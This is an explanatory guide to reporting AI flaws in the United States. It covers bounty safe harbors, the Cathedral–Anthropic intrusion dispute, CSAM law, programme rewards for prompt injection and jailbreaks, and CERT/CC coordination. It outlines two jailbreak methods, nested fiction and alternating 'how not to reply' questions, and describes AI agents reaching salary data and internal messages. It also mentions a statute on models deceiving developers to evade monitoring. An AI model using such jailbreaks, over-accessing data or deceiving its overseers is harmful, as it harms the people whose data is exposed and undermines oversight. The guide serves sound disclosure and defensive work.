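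These are better terms than most researchers had in 2024, but companies have to opt in to them, whereas HackerOne turns on its safe harbor for ordinary security research by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI safe harbor does not change which systems or flaws a programme covers. The exemption from terms of service should make it harder to justify banning a researcher, but HackerOne's announcement includes no explicit promise to keep accounts open.

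Under its bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme but asks people to email them to a separate address. Its safe harbor covers research carried out "in accordance with this Policy", so someone who tests a jailbreak and emails it as invited can't be sure that the safe harbor applies. The rules also don't cover account suspensions. It is sensible to write to the company before testing, describe the planned test, and ask whether the safe harbor would apply and whether the account could be suspended.

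### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

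Cathedral says this was authorised research. Chowdhary says the test took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, and Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, with no access to source code, model weights or customers' conversations. It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk to national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. eSecurity Planet (October 2026), in "AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...", adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules. According to Anthropic's account in Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned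 to a supplier's, and Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Both companies have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security services and benefits from a dramatic finding, while Anthropic would prefer a minor one.

Anthropic has published two sets of rules, and it isn't clear which governed the test. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that a third party owns, operates or controls, even those under an Anthropic web address. The policy didn't cover the agents if they broke into a supplier's servers, but it may have covered them if Anthropic was running the supplier's software itself. Neither company has named the software.

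The rules on data are almost the same in both documents, and they are a bigger problem for Cathedral. Researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it. They must avoid deliberately opening messages or other data, and must not keep any. Cathedral can argue that it needed to open something to show that the access was real, but a list of folder names would usually be enough, and it is hard to see why the proof required salary details and internal messages.

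Cathedral might also argue that its agents opened the messages by accident. Neither set of rules covers this. An agent typically logs what it reads, so one told loosely to explore a system can break the rule against keeping data before anyone has seen what it found. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may receive the text too. Testers would be wise to restrict in code which systems their agents can reach and what they can open, since an agent may not follow a written instruction to be careful.

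The complaint about undisclosed testing is harder to assess. Both documents require researchers to report any data they access by accident, but neither clearly requires a list of failed attempts. Both also call for Anthropic's written agreement before researchers go public, and neither Tangermann nor Chowdhary reports whether Cathedral had it.

On the facts made public so far, Anthropic has the better argument about its rules, at least on access to data, though the flaws may still have been serious. Breaking bounty rules is not in itself a crime, because federal prosecutors apply their own definition of good faith. But Cathedral could lose its safe harbor for breaking them, and under both documents Anthropic alone decides whether it does. HackerOne's standard of joint judgement is meant for disputes like this one, in which the company that suffered the intrusion also judges the intruder's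 motives. If the agents entered the software suppliers' servers, the suppliers could bring their own claims whatever Anthropic decided.

### Material that is illegal to possess

A finder can commit a crime merely by possessing child sexual abuse imagery, even as evidence. US federal law prohibits knowingly possessing it, and research is not a defence. People in the field call this strict liability, though the term is slightly loose because prosecutors must still prove knowledge. The federal definition includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones, although courts are still deciding how far the law can apply to wholly artificial images. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images, shows them to nobody except the police, and promptly destroys or reports them.

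This rules out the usual way of testing a safeguard, which is to try to get past it. A researcher who wants to know whether an image generator will produce such material cannot lawfully find out by prompting it. The company cannot give permission either, because its safe harbor protects against civil claims and not criminal ones, as Longpre and colleagues note. They suggested that governments create safe harbors for this kind of testing. In November 2025, the UK government proposed a similar scheme, under which approved organisations could test whether AI models can generate abuse imagery.

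Researchers can answer some questions without looking at the images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory investigated LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web links to pictures that developers had used to train image generators. His tools compared the pictures' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and a Canadian child protection organisation confirmed the matches. He found hundreds of confirmed cases without having to view or keep the pictures.

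A finder may also come across such an image while testing something else. They should stop at once and not save, copy or forward it, even to the developer. In the United States they can report it to the police or to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and should get legal advice quickly. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems for FLARE-AI and found guidance on abuse imagery in only one, the AI Incident Database. Child safety experts told them that reporters might spread illegal material without meaning to. The report to the developer should therefore describe the flaw in words and leave the image out, even if the form asks for a screenshot.

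## Reporting to the developer and claiming a bounty

American law mostly lets companies set their own rules for reporting flaws. A company's policy determines where to send a report, which flaws the company will examine, what proof it requires, how much it pays and when the finder may publish. Finders should read that policy before writing a report.

### What 264 AI companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, three researchers at the University of Edinburgh studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They chose the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories including model providers, chatbot apps and data science platforms, and left out those that only put a chatbot on their website. They searched for each policy on the main bug bounty platforms, in search engines and in security.txt files, where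 websites list their security contacts. They then checked the company's own site.

They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent took reports under a formal policy without paying, and 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact. Only 8 per cent of model providers had no channel, compared with 68 per cent of companies selling data science platforms.

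Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant passages into 422 pieces of text and sorted them by theme. To check that the sorting was reliable, two of them independently coded the same 100 pieces. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher then coded the rest. The researchers also counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw.

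| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages rest on very few policies. The 71 per cent for prompt injection means 10 mentions out of 14, and doesn't cover the other 200 or so companies. If a fifteenth policy had mentioned it and excluded it, the share would have been 67 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 17 per cent for hallucination, which doesn't match its count of one in seven.) The general pattern is more convincing than any single figure. Companies tend to accept a flaw when the policy describes it in terms of what an attacker gains, such as access to data, and to exclude it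 when the policy describes it in terms of what the model says.

The researchers divided the companies into three groups. They called 46 companies "proactive" for explaining how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mozilla, encourage such reports and give definitions or examples. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, add AI to their existing lists, and eight, which then included OpenAI, direct reports of AI flaws to a separate channel that pays nothing.

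The largest group is the 115 "silent" companies, which accept reports but don't mention AI in their own policies. They may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI.

The remaining 103 companies are "restrictive". This label is a little harsh, since 96 of them have no reporting channel, and some of those may be young firms that have never thought about it. Only the other seven refuse AI reports outright. Tripadvisor, for example, declares all attacks on its AI systems ineligible.

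The researchers then compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The incidents ran to December 2024 and involved 47 of the companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of them, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of such problems. Policies also lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company said it would accept reports of one until 2023, when Google and Microsoft did.

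The mismatch with incidents is probably smaller than it looks. The database relies on news coverage and public submissions, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's embarrassing falsehoods than a vulnerability that a company fixed quietly. The study also measured what companies write, which can differ from what they do, and the scope of ten private programmes was unavailable. Gartner's lists favour established products, so small companies may have even fewer channels. The data end in August 2025, and several large programmes have changed since then.

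### What the main programmes pay for

One of OpenAI's three bounties covers ordinary security vulnerabilities, such as a user reaching data or features beyond their permissions. In March 2026 OpenAI added a public safety bounty for abuse that does not count as a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for prompt injections that hijack someone's agent and make it leak information or do something harmful, for leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and for ways of evading account bans. OpenAI's staff can move a report between the two programmes, so choosing the wrong form shouldn't disqualify it.

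A prompt injection must work at least 50 per cent of the time to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. This saves OpenAI time, because an engineer who tries a qualifying attack three times has at least a seven in eight chance of seeing it work. But the threshold is hard to apply to small samples. If an attack works half the time and the finder tries it 20 times, there is a 41 per cent chance of nine successes or fewer, which would wrongly suggest that it doesn't qualify.

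*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold far too high because a single success can do serious damage. It also quotes a more flexible passage from the programme's rules, which accept "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact". A finder whose attack worked in 8 of 20 attempts should therefore still report it and explain how much harm one success would do.

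According to the same post, the programme had rewarded only six reports, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted or why.

The third OpenAI bounty is for universal jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary campaign into a continuing private programme. To win, a researcher has to defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI sets in advance. In the earlier round, this meant getting answers to five questions. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. Researchers must describe their experience when they apply, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

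Anthropic also separates software flaws from jailbreaks. Its public bounty covers infrastructure and code, and the May 2026 rules require a working demonstration and steps that Anthropic's staff can reproduce. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. The rules exclude "model content and responses" but do not mention prompt injection by name. A prompt injection report that begins with the model's reply may look like a complaint about content, so it is wiser to begin with the files or accounts the injection affected.

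Anthropic has run a series of invitation-only programmes for universal jailbreaks, with rising rewards. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 and, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), would accept only repeatable attacks that consistently produced a variety of bad outputs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a maximum of $25,000 for attacks on filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2026 forum post lists a maximum of $35,000 for a new technique that gets the model to answer a set list of harmful biological questions. Participants need relevant experience and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

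Google has had a dedicated programme for AI flaws since 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says these flaws previously came under a broader programme for product abuse, and that creating a separate one made the scope and rewards clearer. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for one that steals sensitive data. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the total to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Flagship products include Google Search and the Gemini apps. A typical eligible attack would be a calendar invitation with hidden instructions that make the recipient's AI assistant do something the recipient did not intend.

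Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. It defines some flaws by the model's behaviour alone, such as when an input reliably makes a model produce a highly unexpected output. Among the companies studied in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Microsoft had changed its AI terms most often, mainly to adjust bounty amounts and the criteria for judging reports.

Chinese developers offer less for flaws in their models. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the bounties of seven developers and found none for model flaws at DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or the American company xAI. Huawei has a disclosure policy, but the Edinburgh researchers put it in the silent group. Large Chinese technology companies usually take reports of software bugs through their "security response centres", and someone who finds a jailbreak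 may have to try the same address without knowing whether anyone there handles such reports.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs an unusual bounty program called 0DIN that pays for flaws found in other companies' AI systems. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak and up to $15,000 for extracting a model's parameters. It names models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others but none from a Chinese developer, although it has an entry for "other models". Some topics are ineligible. For most Claude models, for example, 0DIN won't buy jailbreaks about illegal drugs.

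For agents, 0DIN's *Program Scope* requires a prompt injection that causes an unauthorised action. 0DIN pays $1,000 to $5,000 if the attacker can read private data, $2,500 to $7,500 if they can change data, and $5,000 to $15,000 if they can run commands.

| Programme | What it pays for | Proof | Reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents and some other abuse | Prompt injection must work at least half the time | From $250 | No terms in the announcement |
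| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks for biology | Defeating a preset challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic public | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Working demonstration | $100 if the report only changes documentation, otherwise varies | No disclosure before written confirmation |
| Anthropic jailbreak | New universal jailbreaks | Answers to preset biological questions | Up to $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
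| Google AI | Attacks that alter accounts or steal data | Clear harm to security | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Google posts reports on request but may decline |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Flaws in other companies' models and agents | For agents, an unauthorised action | $500 to $1,000 for most jailbreaks, up to $15,000 for other flaws | No terms in the scope rules |

### Why most jailbreaks earn nothing

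Companies often say they can't fix jailbreaks the way they fix software. Google says in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", so it tries to limit misuse and leaves the feature in place. OpenAI has argued that bounties suit separate flaws that it can fix directly. Google also points out that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, unlike an attack that reaches someone else's account.

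Duplicate reports are also hard to identify, because one weakness in a model's training may allow hundreds of differently worded jailbreaks. A rule like Anthropic's, with one payment per underlying cause, works well for software because engineers can usually find the faulty code. It is much harder to tell whether two jailbreaks of a model have the same cause, and people who found different wordings would each have a reason to claim a reward.

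Finders and companies also disagree about whether content is harmful. If a chatbot gives partial instructions for picking a lock, the finder may call this dangerous and the company may reply that the same information is in any library. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that merely produce rude language or facts that are easy to find with a search engine. The Edinburgh researchers counted companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws of all kinds. The most common, given by eight companies, was a lack of demonstrable impact. Seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and only two said that they couldn't patch the flaw.

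Critics accept some of this but think companies exclude too much. The forum post argues that developers should at least pay for jailbreaks that give substantial help with weapons or cyberattacks, even if they work only occasionally. A terrorist group might need only one success, and each example is useful for research. Google's point about the user's own session is also weak here, because a weapon would harm people outside the conversation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

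The universal jailbreak programmes largely resolve the companies' own objections. Using a fixed set of questions reduces arguments about what counts as harmful, and requiring a jailbreak to work on all of them excludes many trivial variations. OpenAI and Anthropic are willing to pay large sums for these jailbreaks even though nobody has a complete fix. It seems reasonable not to pay for every jailbreak that produces rude text, but harder to justify excluding those that give serious help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2024 programme covered cybersecurity as well as weapons, so the method can extend beyond biology.

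A flaw that earns no bounty may still be worth reporting. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks by email, and since May 2025 it has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people find on social media and other public sites. Google tells people to use the feedback function inside its products, which is less suited to a long technical report.

### How a bounty affects publication

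A non-disclosure agreement is a contract, so a researcher who breaks one risks a lawsuit as well as losing the reward. Developers have good reasons to ask for one in a biology programme. A published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, and in Anthropic's 2025 programme the participants were testing filters that the company had not yet released. But the agreement may still bind the researcher after the danger has passed. Before signing, the researcher should check whether the agreement covers methods they already knew, ends once the company has fixed the flaw, and lets them warn other developers.

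That last question matters in Case 1, the shared jailbreak. If the researcher signs an agreement with one company and then submits the jailbreak, the agreement might prevent them from telling the other two. Reporting to all three before signing anything would be safer.

Anthropic's public bounty has no separate non-disclosure agreement, but a finder needs the company's written confirmation before disclosing even that a flaw exists. Anthropic says that it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But the rules set no deadline for Anthropic to give its confirmation, so a finder could in principle wait indefinitely.

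Anthropic is stricter with other companies when it finds flaws in their software. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious flaws to 30 days in 2027, because AI makes it more likely someone else will find them. The same reasoning applies to flaws in Anthropic's products, so a finder could fairly ask for a similar deadline.

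The bounty platform may not be able to help a finder who is still waiting. HackerOne has default disclosure guidelines, but its *Is Public Disclosure Right For You?* encourages companies to replace them with their own requirements where necessary. A finder should follow the programme's page where it differs from the defaults.

A researcher can ask Google to post a report on its bounty website. Google removes personal information first and can refuse reports it considers unsuitable. A refusal applies only to Google's own site and doesn't forbid the researcher to publish elsewhere. For the Chrome browser, Google makes reports public automatically 14 weeks after it marks the flaw as fixed. Automatic publication is better for researchers because they don't have to negotiate a date, but it would be hard to apply to a jailbreak that a company never marks as fixed.

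Secrecy also makes the private programmes hard to judge. If nobody wins OpenAI's $50,000 bounty, the safeguards may be excellent, or the programme may have admitted too few skilled people. Outsiders would need to know how many people tried, how long they spent and how close they came.

### The flood of AI-written reports

AI tools have made it easy to produce a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes an unprecedented number of inaccurate or fabricated reports and says some companies have suspended their bounty programmes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering a bounty in January 2026 because of the volume of reports, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

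Google tightened its open-source bounty in March, after receiving reports of bugs that had little effect on security and reports with made-up ways to trigger a vulnerability. In a statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), the company said it would require "higher-quality proof". The article presents this as a ban on AI-generated reports, which goes further than the statement.

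Genuine reports can be a problem too. HackerOne paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws in open-source software, because AI was helping people find flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that Node.js, a platform for running web applications, still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them. Stricter proof requirements would not solve this, because someone still has to fix each flaw that is accurately reported.

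On 1 October 2026 Google suspended most of its open-source bounty, explaining that "the vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 for each flaw since 2022. Google will still handle reports it had already received and new ones about its software supply chain, and it expects to announce a new format in early 2027. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that the timing was awkward because Google had spent much of the year promoting AI as a way to find bugs.

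The suspension has little direct effect on people who find flaws in Gemini, because Google sends flaws closely linked to its AI products to the AI programme, which it did not suspend. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, although some individual rewards have fallen. Google now prefers short reports that contain little beyond a reproducer (the input or code that triggers the bug) and the files needed to check it.

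Demanding quick proof works better for ordinary software than for AI, because a report of a real prompt injection may look like another invented one if the attack fails on the first few tries. The finder can reduce this risk by sending a small script that repeats the attack and records every result.

Using AI to write the report is usually acceptable if a person has checked it. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical, and it requires finders to validate every flaw themselves. Two companies in the Edinburgh study addressed researchers' use of AI, and one of them required researchers to disclose it.

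### Cases 1 and 2 at OpenAI and Google

Suppose that OpenAI and Google make two of the three chatbots in Case 1. OpenAI would probably reject a report of the jailbreak under its public safety bounty. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy, but the researcher may not know of one. If the forbidden answers are about biology, the researcher could apply to the private programme, sign the agreement and attempt the challenge. For any other subject, the researcher would report the jailbreak through OpenAI's unpaid safety channel.

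Google would also refuse to pay for the jailbreak and redirect the researcher to its in-product feedback. The researcher might earn $500 to $1,000 from 0DIN if 0DIN lists the model and does not exclude the subject. Before selling the jailbreak, they should ask whether and how soon 0DIN will tell the developers, and whether the sale limits what they can publish.

Case 2, where the agent leaks files, is much more likely to earn a bounty. If OpenAI sells the agent, the attack fits its safety bounty almost exactly, and the main question is whether it works at least half the time. If the agent is a flagship Google product, the attack could earn up to $15,000 as theft of sensitive data. A report to either company should begin with the stolen dummy files.

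The outcome changes if OpenAI or Google supplies only the model and a smaller company sells the agent. OpenAI's safety bounty is for its own products, so OpenAI might reject the report even though its model followed the hidden instructions. The Edinburgh researchers recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell finders which model they use and where to report its flaws. Until more companies do this, the finder may have to work out which model the agent uses. If the seller is also one of the many companies with no reporting channel, the finder will need a coordinator's help to reach it.

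## Bringing in a coordinator under United States practice

No general American law requires a company to answer a finder's email, or either of them to tell the government about a newly discovered flaw. A coordinator can reach companies that ignore outsiders, give them all the same deadline, and publish the flaw when the deadline passes, but it cannot force a company to fix anything.

CERT/CC, the coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, usually wants finders to try the company first. Its *What is Coordination?* suggests asking for help if the company stops responding, typically for about two weeks. Finders can also ask when a flaw affects several companies or could cause damage on a national scale, or when they want to stay anonymous. CERT/CC has had colleagues who specialise in AI since 2023, when its parent institute set up a response team for AI security incidents (Lucariello, 2023,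 *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team*).

### How CERT/CC handles a report

The finder starts by filling in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, giving the product, the version, a description of the flaw and the conditions an attacker would need. The finder can use a pseudonym. CERT/CC gives the finder's contact details to the companies unless told not to, but keeps one comments box on the form private. Anyone who has signed a bounty programme's non-disclosure agreement should first check whether it allows them to tell a coordinator.

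CERT/CC typically replies within 24 to 48 hours, though it may take longer to decide whether to accept the case. It turns down many valid reports because its staff have limited time. It is likely to decline if the report lacks strong evidence, if the finder only wants a CVE number, or if the product has few users.

CERT/CC also declines reports with low severity scores, which could exclude jailbreaks because their ordinary CVSS score can be zero. But it uses the "environmental" score from version 2 of CVSS, which also counts damage outside the system and the share of systems at risk. When the ordinary score is zero, the formula reduces to 10 × collateral damage × target distribution. The highest settings are 0.5 and 1, which give a score of 5 out of 10. For a product with few users, the distribution factor falls to 0.25 and the score to about 1.3. A dangerous jailbreak therefore has a reasonable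 chance of acceptance if it affects a popular chatbot, but probably not if the chatbot has few users.

If CERT/CC accepts the case, it contacts the companies and starts planning publication. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes by default 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. For a report made on 1 February 2027, that would be 18 March. According to its page on the coordination process, however, the 45 days start from the first attempt to contact the company, which could be a few days later. CERT/CC may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It can also negotiate another date with the companies.

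During those 45 days, CERT/CC helps the company develop and test a fix and alerts downstream companies that use the affected product. If the company never replies, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes anyway. It usually shows a draft to the company and the finder one or two weeks before publication. It posts the company's statement even when the company disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment.

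Before publication, CERT/CC may share the information with companies whose products are unaffected, outside experts, operators of critical infrastructure and its sponsors, which include CISA. It has the final say over what appears on its website. The finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time, unless a contract forbids this.

Finders now also have to choose between CERT/CC and CISA. The two shared an online system called VINCE until 17 September 2026, when CISA launched its own, VINCE-NT. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA is moving active cases to VINCE-NT and leaving closed ones in VINCE. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) describes VINCE-NT as a replacement for VINCE, but CERT/CC said people could still use VINCE to contact its staff.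 Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT.

### Two jailbreaks and seven companies

CERT/CC has already coordinated a case much like Case 1, the shared jailbreak. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025, VU#667211) describes two methods that worked on several chatbots with almost the same wording. David Kuzsmar reported the first, "Inception", in which the user asks the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside it, where the safety rules do not apply. Jacob Liddle reported the second, in which the user asks how the chatbot should *not* reply to a request, then alternates between forbidden and ordinary questions. CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by Inception and seven by Liddle's method.

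It published the note on 25 April 2025. The companies had very different amounts of warning.

| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

The first five companies had slightly more than the default 45 days, but X had less than three weeks. CERT/CC gave no reason for the later notices. It named Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but its note has no entry for Microsoft and doesn't show whether anyone notified the company.

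DeepSeek, the only company with a published statement, did not deny that the jailbreak worked. The example it received apparently included text that looked like the model's secret instructions. DeepSeek said the model had made this text up, so nothing had leaked, and called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The note lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, which is misleading on its own because CERT/CC's description names DeepSeek among the affected services. The two can differ because each company enters its own status, as CERT/CC's *For Vendors* explains.

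CERT/CC also wrote that "various" companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the individual entries show no statement from six of the seven companies. Some may have fixed the problem without saying so, though outsiders can't tell from the note which ones did or whether the fixes worked.

The note describes each method in general terms, without an exact prompt to copy, and has no CVE number. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems. The case shows that CERT/CC will accept reports of jailbreaks and publish without waiting for every company to reply, but it is weaker evidence that coordination gets jailbreaks fixed.

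### One form for many recipients

If CERT/CC declines, the finder may have to contact each developer separately. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed for FLARE-AI had forms with 7 to 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations in some way. The table shows seven of these forms and the one the researchers propose. The longest belongs to MITRE ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

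| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic disclosure form | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | 8 or 9 | 10 to 12 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA incident form | 18 to 20 | 28 to 45 | No | Yes |
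| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 | Yes | Yes |

A longer form isn't necessarily worse. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, how the finder reached it (such as through a website or another company's product) and the finder's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Recipients also said they need to know whether the finder has gone public or is about to, so they can decide what to handle first, but only CERT/CC and Google ask.

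Between June and August 2025 the researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, CERT/CC, CISA and HackerOne. Finders wanted a short form and recipients wanted more detail. The FLARE-AI form is meant to satisfy both. It starts with three yes-or-no questions on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. If the third answer is yes, the form does not accept the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities.

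The finder can download the finished report and send it themselves, or select recipients from a list of dozens of developers, databases, security agencies and coordinators. FLARE-AI then sends each selected recipient a machine-readable copy. It does not keep reports on a central server by default, which limits what a hacker could steal.

The researchers developed the form with CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They say that several of these organisations have committed to connecting to the routing system, but they don't report commitments from all eight, or from most of the dozens of recipients on the list. Some recipients get reports through their ordinary email addresses and can ignore a FLARE-AI report as easily as any other email.

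There is little evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tested whether people could use early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before, and their complaints led to improvements such as an "unknown" option. Nobody has yet published a comparison showing that it increases the number of reports, speeds up their handling or leads to more fixes. The people consulted came mainly from North America and Europe, so it is also unclear how well the form would suit a Chinese developer.

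FLARE-AI also doesn't do some of a coordinator's work. It can send one jailbreak report to three companies in a minute, but nobody then follows up with a company that doesn't answer or gets all three to agree on a publication date. The same research group had proposed a "Disclosure Coordination Center" that would track flaws and developers' responses. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the group was discussing a pilot with partners in April 2025. For now, it makes sense to use FLARE-AI to write and distribute the report, and to include CERT/CC among the recipients if the timing needs to be coordinated.

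### What federal law requires

A 2020 directive requires federal civilian agencies to publish a disclosure policy, as Vumetric's *CISA launches US federal vulnerability disclosure platform* (2021) explains. CISA (2021) also opened a shared website where agencies can receive reports. Someone who finds that an agency's public chatbot reveals personal records can therefore expect published instructions for reporting the flaw. The directive does not require the finder to report it, or the chatbot's maker to have a policy for its other customers.

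CISA's new Gold Eagle scheme checks software flaws found with AI and removes duplicate reports, but relies on "voluntary collaboration" from AI developers and infrastructure operators, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will create a broader federal duty to report incidents. Many organisations in sectors such as energy and health care will have to tell CISA about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Neither duty applies until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. SC Media reported that CISA planned to finish the rule in September 2026. An organisation that might be covered should check whether the final rule has been published and when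 it takes effect before relying on the 72-hour limit.

This law would apply to the victim of an attack. A hospital might have to report that someone had used an AI agent to shut down its systems, but neither the agent's maker nor a researcher who showed in a laboratory that this could happen would have to report anything under the Act. Other American laws are similar. Every state, for instance, requires businesses to notify people after certain breaches of their personal data, but not after finding a flaw that could have led to one.

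### State laws on the largest AI models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale few companies have reached. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

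The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such risks involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
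- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

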